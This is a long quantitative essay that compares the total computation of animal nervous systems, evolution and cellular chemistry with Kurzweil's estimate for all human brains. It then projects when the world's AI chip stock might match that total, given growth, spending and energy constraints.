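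The roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, is a reasonable stand-in for the rest, because most soil nematodes are about its size or smaller. A nematode's neuron count also seems to vary little with its size: *Ascaris*, a parasite that can grow longer than 20 centimeters, has about as many neurons as *C. elegans*. The soil total is then:

4.4 × 10^20 nematodes × 302 neurons ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 neurons

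That is almost 190 times the human total. Ray estimated that the ocean floor has another 9 × 10^19 nematodes and similar animals, a fifth as many as the soil has. Older sources mention several million nematodes per square meter on both land and sea floor. If there were five million per square meter everywhere, nematodes would have 7.7 × 10^23 neurons.

Ray's summary and main text give different neuron totals for all animals. The inputs support a range of about 2 × 10^23 to 10^24 neurons, or 300 to 1,400 times the human total. Nematodes, fish and small arthropods each contribute a large share, so even if the estimate for one of them were wrong, the total would still be far above the human total.

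### The same comparison in synapses

Human neurons have far more synapses than a worm's. A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so all people together have 8 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^24.

The synapse count for *C. elegans* depends on the reconstruction. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* uses a map with 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 electrical junctions. *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data* uses a newer one with 20,589 chemical synapses. These counts give about 20 to 70 synapses per neuron, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 in a human brain. With that many per neuron, soil nematodes together have 3 to 9 × 10^24 synapses, which is close to the human total, although they have almost 190 times as many neurons as humans.

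For insects, the fly brain map by Dorkenwald and colleagues has 54.5 million synapses between neurons. Their software detected about 130 million in the whole brain, including many that it couldn't attach to a traced neuron at both ends. The fly therefore has about 390 to 930 synapses per neuron. A fly larva, whose brain is closer in size to a springtail's, has about 3,000 neurons and half a million synapses, or 170 per neuron. The table applies these ratios to the other groups, though for fish this is only a guess.

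| Group | Synapses | Total synapses | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10^14–10^15 each | 8 × 10^23–8 × 10^24 | 1 |
| Soil nematodes | 6,400–20,600 each | 3–9 × 10^24 | 0.3–11 |
| Ants | 390–930 per neuron | 4 × 10^23–3 × 10^24 | 0.05–3 |
| Other larger soil arthropods | 5 × 10^7–1.3 × 10^8 each | 5 × 10^24–7 × 10^25 | 0.7–80 |
| Mites and springtails | 170–930 per neuron | 9 × 10^24–5 × 10^25 | 1–60 |
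| Fish | 390–930 per neuron | 2 × 10^25–1.4 × 10^26 | 2–160 |

The ranges in the last column are wide partly because the human synapse count is uncertain by a factor of ten. For the larger arthropods, uncertainty about how many are alive adds another factor of five. They could have fewer synapses in total than people if they are 1 percent of soil arthropods, but they have at least three times as many if they are 5 percent.

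The fly's synapse count is also somewhat inflated compared with a human's. In a fly's brain, one site that releases neurotransmitter often faces several receiving neurons, and Dorkenwald and colleagues count each link as a separate synapse. A release site in the human cortex usually faces only one receiving neuron.

If an average synapse does the same amount of work in every animal, adding all the animals in this table would multiply the human total by between 5 and 300. Kurzweil's 10^26 would become 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^28. His guess would then be too low, but by much less than it would be if judged by neuron counts.

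### Neurons that don't spike

Multiplying the number of synapses by a firing rate doesn't work for nematodes, because most of their neurons don't signal with spikes. Instead, a typical *C. elegans* neuron uses graded signaling, in which its voltage rises and falls smoothly and the amount of neurotransmitter it releases changes with the voltage. A graded voltage fades as it spreads along a fiber, so animals with long axons need spikes to carry signals reliably, but a worm one millimeter long can mostly do without them. Graded signaling also occurs in larger animals, such as in the light-sensitive cells of the human eye.

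A neuron that never spikes has a firing rate of zero, so the usual formula would give it no computation at all, which is clearly wrong. A simulation has to recalculate each synapse at regular time steps instead, and the result depends on the length of the step. With 10^4 synapses per worm:

4.4 × 10^20 worms × 10^4 synapses × 10 updates per second ≈ 4 × 10^25 updates per second

A simulation that updated every nematode synapse 1,000 times a second would perform 4 × 10^27 updates per second. Updating every human synapse at the same rate would take 8 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^27 updates per second, so the two totals would be about equal. All human brains together have only 8 × 10^22 to 8 × 10^24 synaptic events per second, but that figure counts occasional spikes and isn't comparable to a nematode total based on continuous updating.

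A fair comparison depends on how quickly a worm's voltages change in ways that affect its behavior. A crawling worm takes about a second to bend its body one way and back, so a few dozen updates per second might be enough. Many nematodes are also inactive much of the time. Van den Hoogen and colleagues found 38 percent of nematodes in sub-Arctic regions, where the soil is frozen for months. Since no one knows how much computation an average nematode does, the evidence supports little more than a ratio of synapses.

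### The neurons evolution has used

People who forecast AI have also added up the computation that nervous systems performed over evolutionary history. If evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, that total might indicate how much computation a computer would need for a similar search.

Ray measured this in neuron-years, where one neuron alive for one year counts as one. The low estimate assumes that today's number of neurons, at the bottom of the range, has existed since insects appeared:

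2.3 × 10^23 neurons × 4.7 × 10^8 years ≈ 10^32 neuron-years

The high estimate starts 540 million years ago and assumes that the number of neurons rose and fell with the total mass of plants and animals, which gives 7 × 10^32 neuron-years. Vertebrates, most of them fish, account for 1.5 to 5 × 10^31. If about 107 billion people have ever lived, and they lived 30 years on average, humans add 3 × 10^23, or at most a few billionths of the total.

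In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, drawing on earlier work with Carl Shulman, Bostrom made a deliberately generous estimate of the number of neurons in all animals. He gave each of 10^19 insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, which makes 10^24, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10^25. Most of those 10^19 are really mites and springtails, which have much smaller brains, so his total is at least ten times Ray's. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution within one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The range is so wide mainly because the computation needed to model a neuron varies so much.

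Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines includes a similar figure, which she calls the evolution anchor. According to *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022), it assumes that training a system would take about as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons, because engineers' methods should be about as efficient as natural selection. Cotra gave this hypothesis a weight of only 10 percent. She took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, performing 10^4 FLOP/s, with 10^21 of them alive at any time:

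10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra also compared nematodes with people in passing. By her assumptions, nematodes together perform 10^25 FLOP/s, while seven billion people at 10^15 each perform 7 × 10^24. Their total synapse counts are also close.

Her rate comes to about 30 FLOP/s per neuron. Applying it to Ray's neuron-years gives 10^41 to 7 × 10^41 FLOP, much the same result. Using the Hodgkin–Huxley model's 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron instead would give about 10^46 FLOP.

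None of these figures is a safe upper limit on what a computer search would need, because they count the computation inside nervous systems but leave out the world the animals lived in. A simulated evolution would also need bodies, predators and food, and simulating those could take more computation than simulating the neurons.

Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, raise a different problem. Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. This would be true even if evolution almost always failed to produce intelligence elsewhere, so Earth's history could greatly understate how much searching it usually takes. Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that might support the argument despite this. But evolution wasn't aiming at intelligence, and a process that was might need much less searching.

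### Counting chemistry in every cell

Some writers count the chemistry of all living things as computation. By this definition, animals are a minor part of the total because most cells belong to plants and microbes.

The astronomer Greg Laughlin counts the copying of DNA. In *the singularity — an in-progress update* (2025), he repeats a calculation he first published in 2014. Living things produce about 10^18 grams of new cells each year. He assumes that a cell weighs a billionth of a gram and contains a billion base pairs, the paired units that spell out its genetic code, and that copying each pair takes about ten bit operations:

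10^18 grams ÷ 10^-9 grams per cell = 10^27 cells per year

10^27 cells × 10^9 base pairs × 10 operations ÷ (3 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^29 bit operations per second

A gram of bacteria contains only about five times as much DNA as a gram of Laughlin's large cells, because a bacterium has far less DNA than one of those cells but is also about a thousand times lighter. The result therefore doesn't depend much on which kind of cell one assumes.

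A bit operation is a much smaller step than a FLOP. Laughlin counts 100 bit operations per FLOP when he estimates the computation done by machines. At that rate, 3 × 10^29 bit operations per second corresponds to 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s, thirty times Kurzweil's total for humans.

In 2015 Hanna Landenmark, Duncan Forgan and Charles Cockell got a much larger number by counting the reading of DNA instead of its copying. They estimated that living things contain about 5 × 10^37 bases of DNA. A cell reads a gene at roughly 30 bases per second, so reading all this DNA at once would take more than 10^39 operations per second. They called this potential computing power because cells read only a small part of their DNA at any moment. Laughlin's figure is about five billion times smaller because he counted only the copying that actually happens.

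Counts of DNA copying are not comparable with estimates of thinking, because when a cell copies its DNA, the output is the same as the input, apart from rare errors. If copying counted as thought, a growing forest would think more than the people in a city. Carlsmith counts chemistry inside a neuron only if it changes the signals the neuron sends, and almost none of the world's DNA copying does. An estimate that includes DNA copying should also include the chemistry in human brains. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating one brain's metabolism would take 10^25 FLOP/s, so eight billion brains would take about 10^35 FLOP/s.

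Cells without neurons do process information. A bacterium can find food by sensing whether nutrient concentration is rising as it swims, and cells switch genes on and off in response to their surroundings. This is computation in the ordinary sense, but the number of DNA bases copied or read doesn't measure it. It makes more sense to count DNA copying in estimates of evolution's search, because each copy may introduce a mutation that selection can act on.

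### Does adding up tiny nervous systems measure intelligence?

Godfrey and Gronenberg argue that a brain's computational power comes from its number of neurons and synapses, which they compare to the number of transistors in a processor. On that view, a worm's neurons should add something to the total. The fairy wasp, with fewer than 10,000 neurons, can fly, walk, mate, find a host and lay its eggs. Gronenberg told Stolte that a small insect may use one or a few neurons for a job that takes thousands in a human brain. If so, counting neurons understates how much insects compute relative to people.

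But the same efficiency makes neuron counts a poor guide to ability. *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?* describes models of how bees judge numbers of objects. One model needs only four simple units, and another with a single spiking neuron did about as well as honeybees. A honeybee has nearly a million neurons, so its total neuron count is a very poor measure of how much work any one task takes. The transistor comparison has a similar weakness, since counting a V100's transistors overstates its speed by a factor of 200,000.

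A larger difficulty is that the animals don't work together. People can pass one another a few bits per second and build on what others have learned. Nematodes exchange some chemical signals, but one worm can't give another part of a problem to solve. A billion of them can search a billion patches of soil at once, but none can do anything that requires more than about 300 neurons. Ants are a partial exception, because a colony can find food and choose a nest using information that no single worker has.

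Most of this computation is also repetition. The new fly map largely agrees with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain on the number of cells of each type and on the strong connections. Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore expect one fly's wiring diagram to be useful for studying any wild-type fly of the species. Human brains repeat one another's computation too, but people learn different languages and trades, while two nematodes of the same species have almost the same few hundred neurons doing the same few things.

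Whether the sum is useful depends on the question. Simulating every animal separately would take hardware for all of them, however similar they were. The sum also matters for evolution, because each animal was a separate trial, and perhaps for ethics. *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* (Grilo, 2025) estimates the total welfare of various species by multiplying the number of animals by each one's capacity for welfare and other factors. Two identical worms in pain may be worse than one, but they can't solve a harder problem than one can, so it makes sense to leave nematodes out when comparing intelligence.

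## Why the total is treated as fixed, and how machine computing compares

Kurzweil compared his 10^26 estimate for human brains with the growth of machine computing. He expected machines to overtake human brains because machine computing was growing exponentially, while biological intelligence was "an old, mature paradigm", as he said in his talk for Edge. His argument only requires the human total to stay nearly constant for a few decades. Whether it does depends on the number of people, the number of neurons in each brain, how fast the neurons signal and how much energy they can use.

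### How much the human total can change

Population has changed the most. About 6.3 billion people were alive when Kurzweil spoke in 2002, and 8.3 billion are alive now, roughly 30 percent more. The United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight decline. In orders of magnitude, the growth still to come is small:

log10(10.3 ÷ 8.3) ≈ 0.09

Kurzweil's round figure of ten billion people will be about right in the second half of this century.

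The number of neurons per brain changes much more slowly. At Kurzweil's rate for evolution, a cubic inch every hundred thousand years, a human brain grows by about a thousandth of one percent per century. An aging population might have a larger effect. The older women in Lent's study had 22 percent fewer neurons than the men in Azevedo's. Goriely doubted that age explained the difference, but even if it did, and a quarter of all people were that old, the human total would be only 5 or 6 percent lower than if no one were.

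Signaling speed depends on how fast ions cross a membrane and neurotransmitters diffuse across a synapse, and these processes don't improve from one generation to the next. Neurons also couldn't fire much more often on average, because the brain couldn't power the extra spikes, according to Lennie's energy budget.

Population is therefore the only factor likely to matter this century, and it should raise the total by about a quarter at most.

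### What could break the assumption

For the total to fall tenfold, the population would have to fall to about 830 million. If women everywhere had 1.4 children on average, each generation would be about two-thirds the size of the one before, and the population would take nearly six generations, or about 170 years, to fall that far. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could reduce the population that much far sooner.

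A tenfold rise is harder to imagine. If genetic enhancement gave one baby in ten twice the usual number of neurons from now on, the total would be 10 percent higher once everyone born earlier had died. For a tenfold rise, everyone would need ten times as many neurons. If these used energy at the present rate, each brain would need 200 watts, twice what a whole resting body uses now.

Brain implants raise the question of whether to count their operations as human or machine computing. Kurzweil expects people to extend their minds by connecting them to computers, but chips would perform the added operations. If those operations counted as human, the human total would grow as fast as machine computing, and there would be no crossover to forecast.

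Education has changed what people can do far more than any of this, but it doesn't change the count of operations. Learning alters the strength of synapses, and a model of a brain needs about the same number of operations per second whatever those strengths are. A student who learns calculus can solve problems that the best mathematicians of antiquity couldn't, with no more neurons than they had. Humanity's abilities have grown a great deal since 2002, while its total brain computation has grown only with the population.

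### Changing slowly and being known precisely

A total can be nearly fixed and still be poorly known. For example, the number of grains of sand in the Sahara hardly changes from year to year, but nobody knows it to within a factor of ten.

The total computing power of human brains will likely change by about a tenth of an order of magnitude this century, while the range that Carlsmith considers plausible for one brain spans four orders of magnitude. The human total is close to a horizontal line on a graph of computing power over time, as Kurzweil said, but nobody knows how high to draw the line.

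### The world's stock of AI chips

Machine computing is easier to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates sales of AI chips by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7, for instance, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

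Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which gives:

2 × 10^7 chips × 10^15 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s

The Russian technology site iXBT reports a newer estimate of the stock's growth in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), whose title means "Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year". The 4.6 is growth in a measure of how well the chips run AI agents. Their combined peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Sales up to mid-2025 came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, so 2.6-fold growth brings the stock to about 31 million by mid-2026. If it has since grown at 2.5-fold a year, it will be about 50 million at the end of 2026.

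| Date | Stock, in H100-equivalents | FLOP/s | Human brains matched, at 10^16 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 12 million | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1.2 million |
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 2 × 10^22 | 2 million |
| Mid-2026 | about 31 million | 3.1 × 10^22 | 3.1 million |
| End of 2026 (extrapolated) | about 50 million | 5 × 10^22 | 5 million |

By Kurzweil's figure for one brain, the world's AI chips can now perform as much computation as the brains of everyone in a large city. At 10^13 operations per second per brain, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, they match the brains of five billion people.

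In a similar comparison, AI Impacts estimated that all the world's computers, not just AI chips, could perform between 2 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2015. At 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, that equaled the computation of 20,000 to 150,000 brains. The AI chips sold by the end of 2026 will have 33 to 250 times that capacity.

Epoch AI's count leaves out phones, laptops and chips from smaller designers. Five billion phones at 10^12 FLOP/s each would add 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a tenth of the stock at the end of 2026. The count also includes worn-out chips, but these matter little while sales grow so fast that most of the capacity is less than two years old.

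### Sales and stock

Epoch AI's most widely quoted growth rate is for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI, as Nvidia's H100 reached customers after the release of ChatGPT.

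The stock can grow at a very different rate from sales. Suppose sales had stayed at about 4 million H100-equivalents a quarter after the end of 2025. The stock would still have grown by 80 percent in 2026, from 20 to 36 million. Growth would then have slowed to 44 percent in 2027 and 31 percent in 2028, because the same addition is a smaller share of a larger stock.

If sales instead keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too. The two rates have now nearly converged. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives average growth in the stock of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which includes the surge of 2023. The stock tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. For the next few years, 2.5-fold a year is therefore a reasonable rate for both sales and the stock, provided that sales don't slow down.

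The nine-month doubling in computing power comes partly from faster chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, for example, Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes for Google rose by about 65 percent in number but doubled in computing power. News reports sometimes apply the nine-month doubling to the number of chips. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, start from 20 million chips and project about 200 million by the end of 2028, but computing power could grow tenfold by then with far fewer chips.

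### When machines would pass brains

If machine computing grows by the same factor every year and the human total stays still, the time until they are equal is:

years = ln(human total ÷ machine total) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

For a human total of 10^26, starting from 2 × 10^22 at the end of 2025 and growing 2.5-fold a year:

ln(10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^22)) ÷ ln 2.5 = 8.52 ÷ 0.916 ≈ 9.3 years

That puts the crossover in 2035. The table repeats the calculation for other totals and adds a slower and a faster growth rate.

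| Human total, operations per second | Per-brain estimate | Years from the end of 2025, at 2.5-fold | Crossover at 2-fold | Crossover at 2.5-fold | Crossover at 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 × 10^22 | 10^13 | 1.6 | 2028 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 8.3 × 10^23 | 10^14 | 4.1 | 2031 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 8.3 × 10^24 | 10^15 | 6.6 | 2034 | 2032 | 2031 |
| 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 9.3 | 2038 | 2035 | 2033 |
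| 8.3 × 10^26 | 10^17 | 11.6 | 2041 | 2037 | 2035 |
| 8.3 × 10^30 | 10^21 | 21.7 | 2054 | 2047 | 2044 |

If machine computing grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold error in the per-brain estimate moves the crossover by two and a half years, and Carlsmith's whole range moves it by ten. A population 7 percent larger in 2035 than now would delay it by only about a month. Treating the human total as fixed is therefore a very good approximation for this purpose, even though its value is too uncertain to treat as known.

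### Kurzweil's forecast of the 2020s

By Kurzweil's own total of 10^26, the crossover he forecast for the 2020s will almost certainly come later. The world's AI chips will have about 1/2,000 of that capacity at the end of 2026. Their capacity would have to grow more than twelvefold in each of the following three years to reach 10^26 by the end of 2029.

He could still be right if brains need less computation than he thought. At 2.5-fold growth, the stock will be about 8 × 10^23 FLOP/s at the end of 2029, or roughly 9 × 10^13 for each person alive. That is just below the 10^14 per brain that Kurzweil adopted in 2012, so on his estimate the crossover would come in early 2030. On an estimate of 10^13, it would come in 2027. The illustrative curve used earlier for the human total, with its standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, gives about a one in four chance of a crossover by the end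 of 2029.

Kurzweil's forecast required machine computing to double every year, from the 6.5 × 10^17 instructions per second that Hilbert and López's data imply for 2002 to 10^26 by the end of 2029. From 2002 to the end of 2026 it grew by about 60 percent a year on average, close to the 58 percent they found for 1986 to 2007. This comparison is rough, because the early figure counts instructions on ordinary computers and the late one counts arithmetic on AI chips. Still, it suggests that growth was slower than the forecast required for most of the period and has been faster only in the last few years.

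His forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by about 2023 did worse. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the H100's price at its release in 2022 as $34,000, or about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s for $1,000, and twice that with 8-bit numbers. His forecast was therefore too high by a factor of 170 to 340. The computing power of AI chips per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, rather than every year. At that rate, $1,000 won't buy 10^16 calculations per second until the early 2040s.

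The world total has come much closer to his forecast than the price has, because companies have spent far more on computers than you would expect from a curve of computing power per $1,000. He was also right that the gap would shrink enormously. It has fallen from a factor of about 150 million in 2002 to about 2,000 now.

### How long the growth can last

An extrapolation to 2027 needs only one more year of growth at the present rate, but an extrapolation to 2035 needs nine. Spending is the first obstacle. AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so sales can grow 2.5-fold only if spending nearly doubles:

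2.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.9

Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost one percent of world output. If that spending grew 1.9-fold each year, it would equal today's entire world output by about 2033. Epoch AI concludes that such growth can't continue unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

Construction may slow the growth of machine computing sooner. AI developers could once rent the few computers they needed. They then had to buy tens of thousands of chips, which takes lengthy negotiation, and the next steps require new data centers and chip factories. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that these delays will reduce the growth of investment. Sales may already be slowing, but Epoch AI finds that the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation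 of chips.

Slower growth would delay the later crossovers by years. Suppose sales grow 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2028, when companies would be spending nearly $4 trillion a year, and that spending then stays level while chips keep getting 30 percent more cost-effective each year. The crossover for 8.3 × 10^22 would still come in 2027. For 8.3 × 10^24 it would move from 2032 to 2037, and for 10^26 from 2035 to 2046, or about a year after that if chips wear out after five years.

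Energy is the other constraint. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates how much computation a civilization could perform with a given power supply. The name comes from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 ranked civilizations by whether they control the power of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Sharma's formula is:

operations per second = total power × share used for computing × operations per joule

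Sharma takes 10^12 FLOP per joule as a realistic efficiency for AI computing in 2026. It is well below the chips' advertised peak because it allows for cooling, moving data and idle time. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts in all. If people put all of that into computing and none into food, heat or transport, they would get:

2 × 10^13 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s

This maximum is a fifth of Kurzweil's total. Sharma describes the gap between today's computing and the maximum as depending mainly on how much energy people choose to allocate. At lower estimates of the brain's computation, allocating more energy would be enough for machines to match all human brains. At 10^16 per brain, even the maximum falls short, and machines can match the total only if computers become more efficient or humanity produces more energy.

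The leading chips do about 40 percent more computation per joule each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, they would be about 20 times as efficient in nine years, and performing 10^26 FLOP/s in 2035 would take 5 × 10^12 watts. That is a quarter of all the power humanity uses now and about a hundred times what data centers used in 2024. By comparison, all human brains together run on about 1.7 × 10^11 watts.

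The same paper provides a useful check on Epoch AI's count because it starts from electricity instead of sales. Data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 4.7 × 10^10 watts. Sharma divides this by 1.3 to remove cooling and other overhead, assumes that 5 to 30 percent of the rest goes to AI, and multiplies by 10^12 FLOP per joule to get 1.8 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so it was about 7 million at the end of 2024, or 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This falls within Sharma's range, although that range is wide.

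Sharma also concludes that brains are far more energy-efficient than AI hardware, but this depends on the per-brain estimate. At Sharma's central figure of 10^16 operations per second, a 20-watt brain performs 5 × 10^14 operations per joule, 500 times as many as AI hardware. At 10^13 operations per second, it performs 5 × 10^11 per joule, half as many as AI hardware.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

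H100-equivalents measure what chips could do under ideal conditions. In practice, a chip spends much of its time waiting for data, and some chips sit in warehouses or half-built data centers. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. *AI Chip Sales* notes that actual performance can differ from the specifications, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes the same point about large training runs.

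Together, these discounts delay the crossover less than a tenfold error in the per-brain estimate would. If only 60% of chips are running, the crossover comes about seven months later. If those chips also achieve only a third of their peak speed, that adds another 14 months.

Peak arithmetic speed may also miss improvements that matter. A model working as an agent has to process a long record of what it has read and done, so memory and the links between chips often limit it more than arithmetic does. Epoch AI therefore built an index of how many such tasks a chip could handle at once, assuming about 262,000 tokens of stored text and 1,000 new ones for each request. By this index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, with a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold.

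Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. They supplied about 73 percent of the capacity for agents but half of the peak speed. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, one Blackwell model, the GB300, has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next generation to improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2. The index is theoretical, and when Epoch AI checked it with a model called Kimi K3, the GB300 handled about half as much work as predicted.

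Using 4.6 in the crossover formula would bring every date much closer, but the result would mean little. No one knows how a brain would score on the index, so there is no comparable human total.

### Smaller numbers, faster chips

Part of the growth in machine computing comes from making each operation simpler. AI developers have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and even 4-bit ones, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. By Sharma's figures, the supercomputer El Capitan performs 5.9 × 10^10 operations per joule in a standard test with 64-bit numbers. Nvidia's B200 chip has an advertised peak of about 4 × 10^13 operations per joule with 4-bit numbers, nearly 700 times as many. Some of that gap exists because El Capitan's figure was achieved in a test while the B200's is a peak, but much of it comes from the B200's operations being simpler.

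Whether lower-precision operations should count depends on how much precision is needed to imitate a brain. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit operations would be enough. If so, the fair comparison uses the H100's 8-bit speed, about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and every crossover in the table comes nine months earlier. It is more doubtful that 4-bit operations would be enough, though a 4-bit number stores nearly as much as the 4.7 bits that Bartol's group estimated for a synapse. Epoch AI sees little or no room to reduce precision below the present formats, so future growth will have to come from better chips or more of them.

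### Ability before the crossover

The most serious objection is that the crossover may not mark anything important. A model that works at an expert's level on many written tasks can run on about 10^13 FLOP/s, so AI can match people at those tasks while the world's machines still have far less computing capacity than all human brains combined. According to Satariano and colleagues, in May 2026 AI solved a mathematical problem that had stumped experts for 80 years. All the world's AI chips then had about 1/3,000 of the capacity in Kurzweil's total for human brains, and solving the problem took only a small part of them.

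Passing 10^26 would not give machines any particular ability either. Much of today's hardware does work that has little to do with general intelligence. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. The five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025.

Machine computing is also more concentrated than human computing. Each brain belongs to one person, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A company can apply a large block of it to one problem. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At Kurzweil's figure, that equals 170,000 brains, which is a negligible share of humanity but more people than almost any research project has employed.

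In the first half of 2026, the combined capacity of the world's AI chips passed that of all researchers at work, which is about 2.4 × 10^22 operations per second if each brain performs 10^16. If the true number per brain is lower, the chips passed the researchers earlier.
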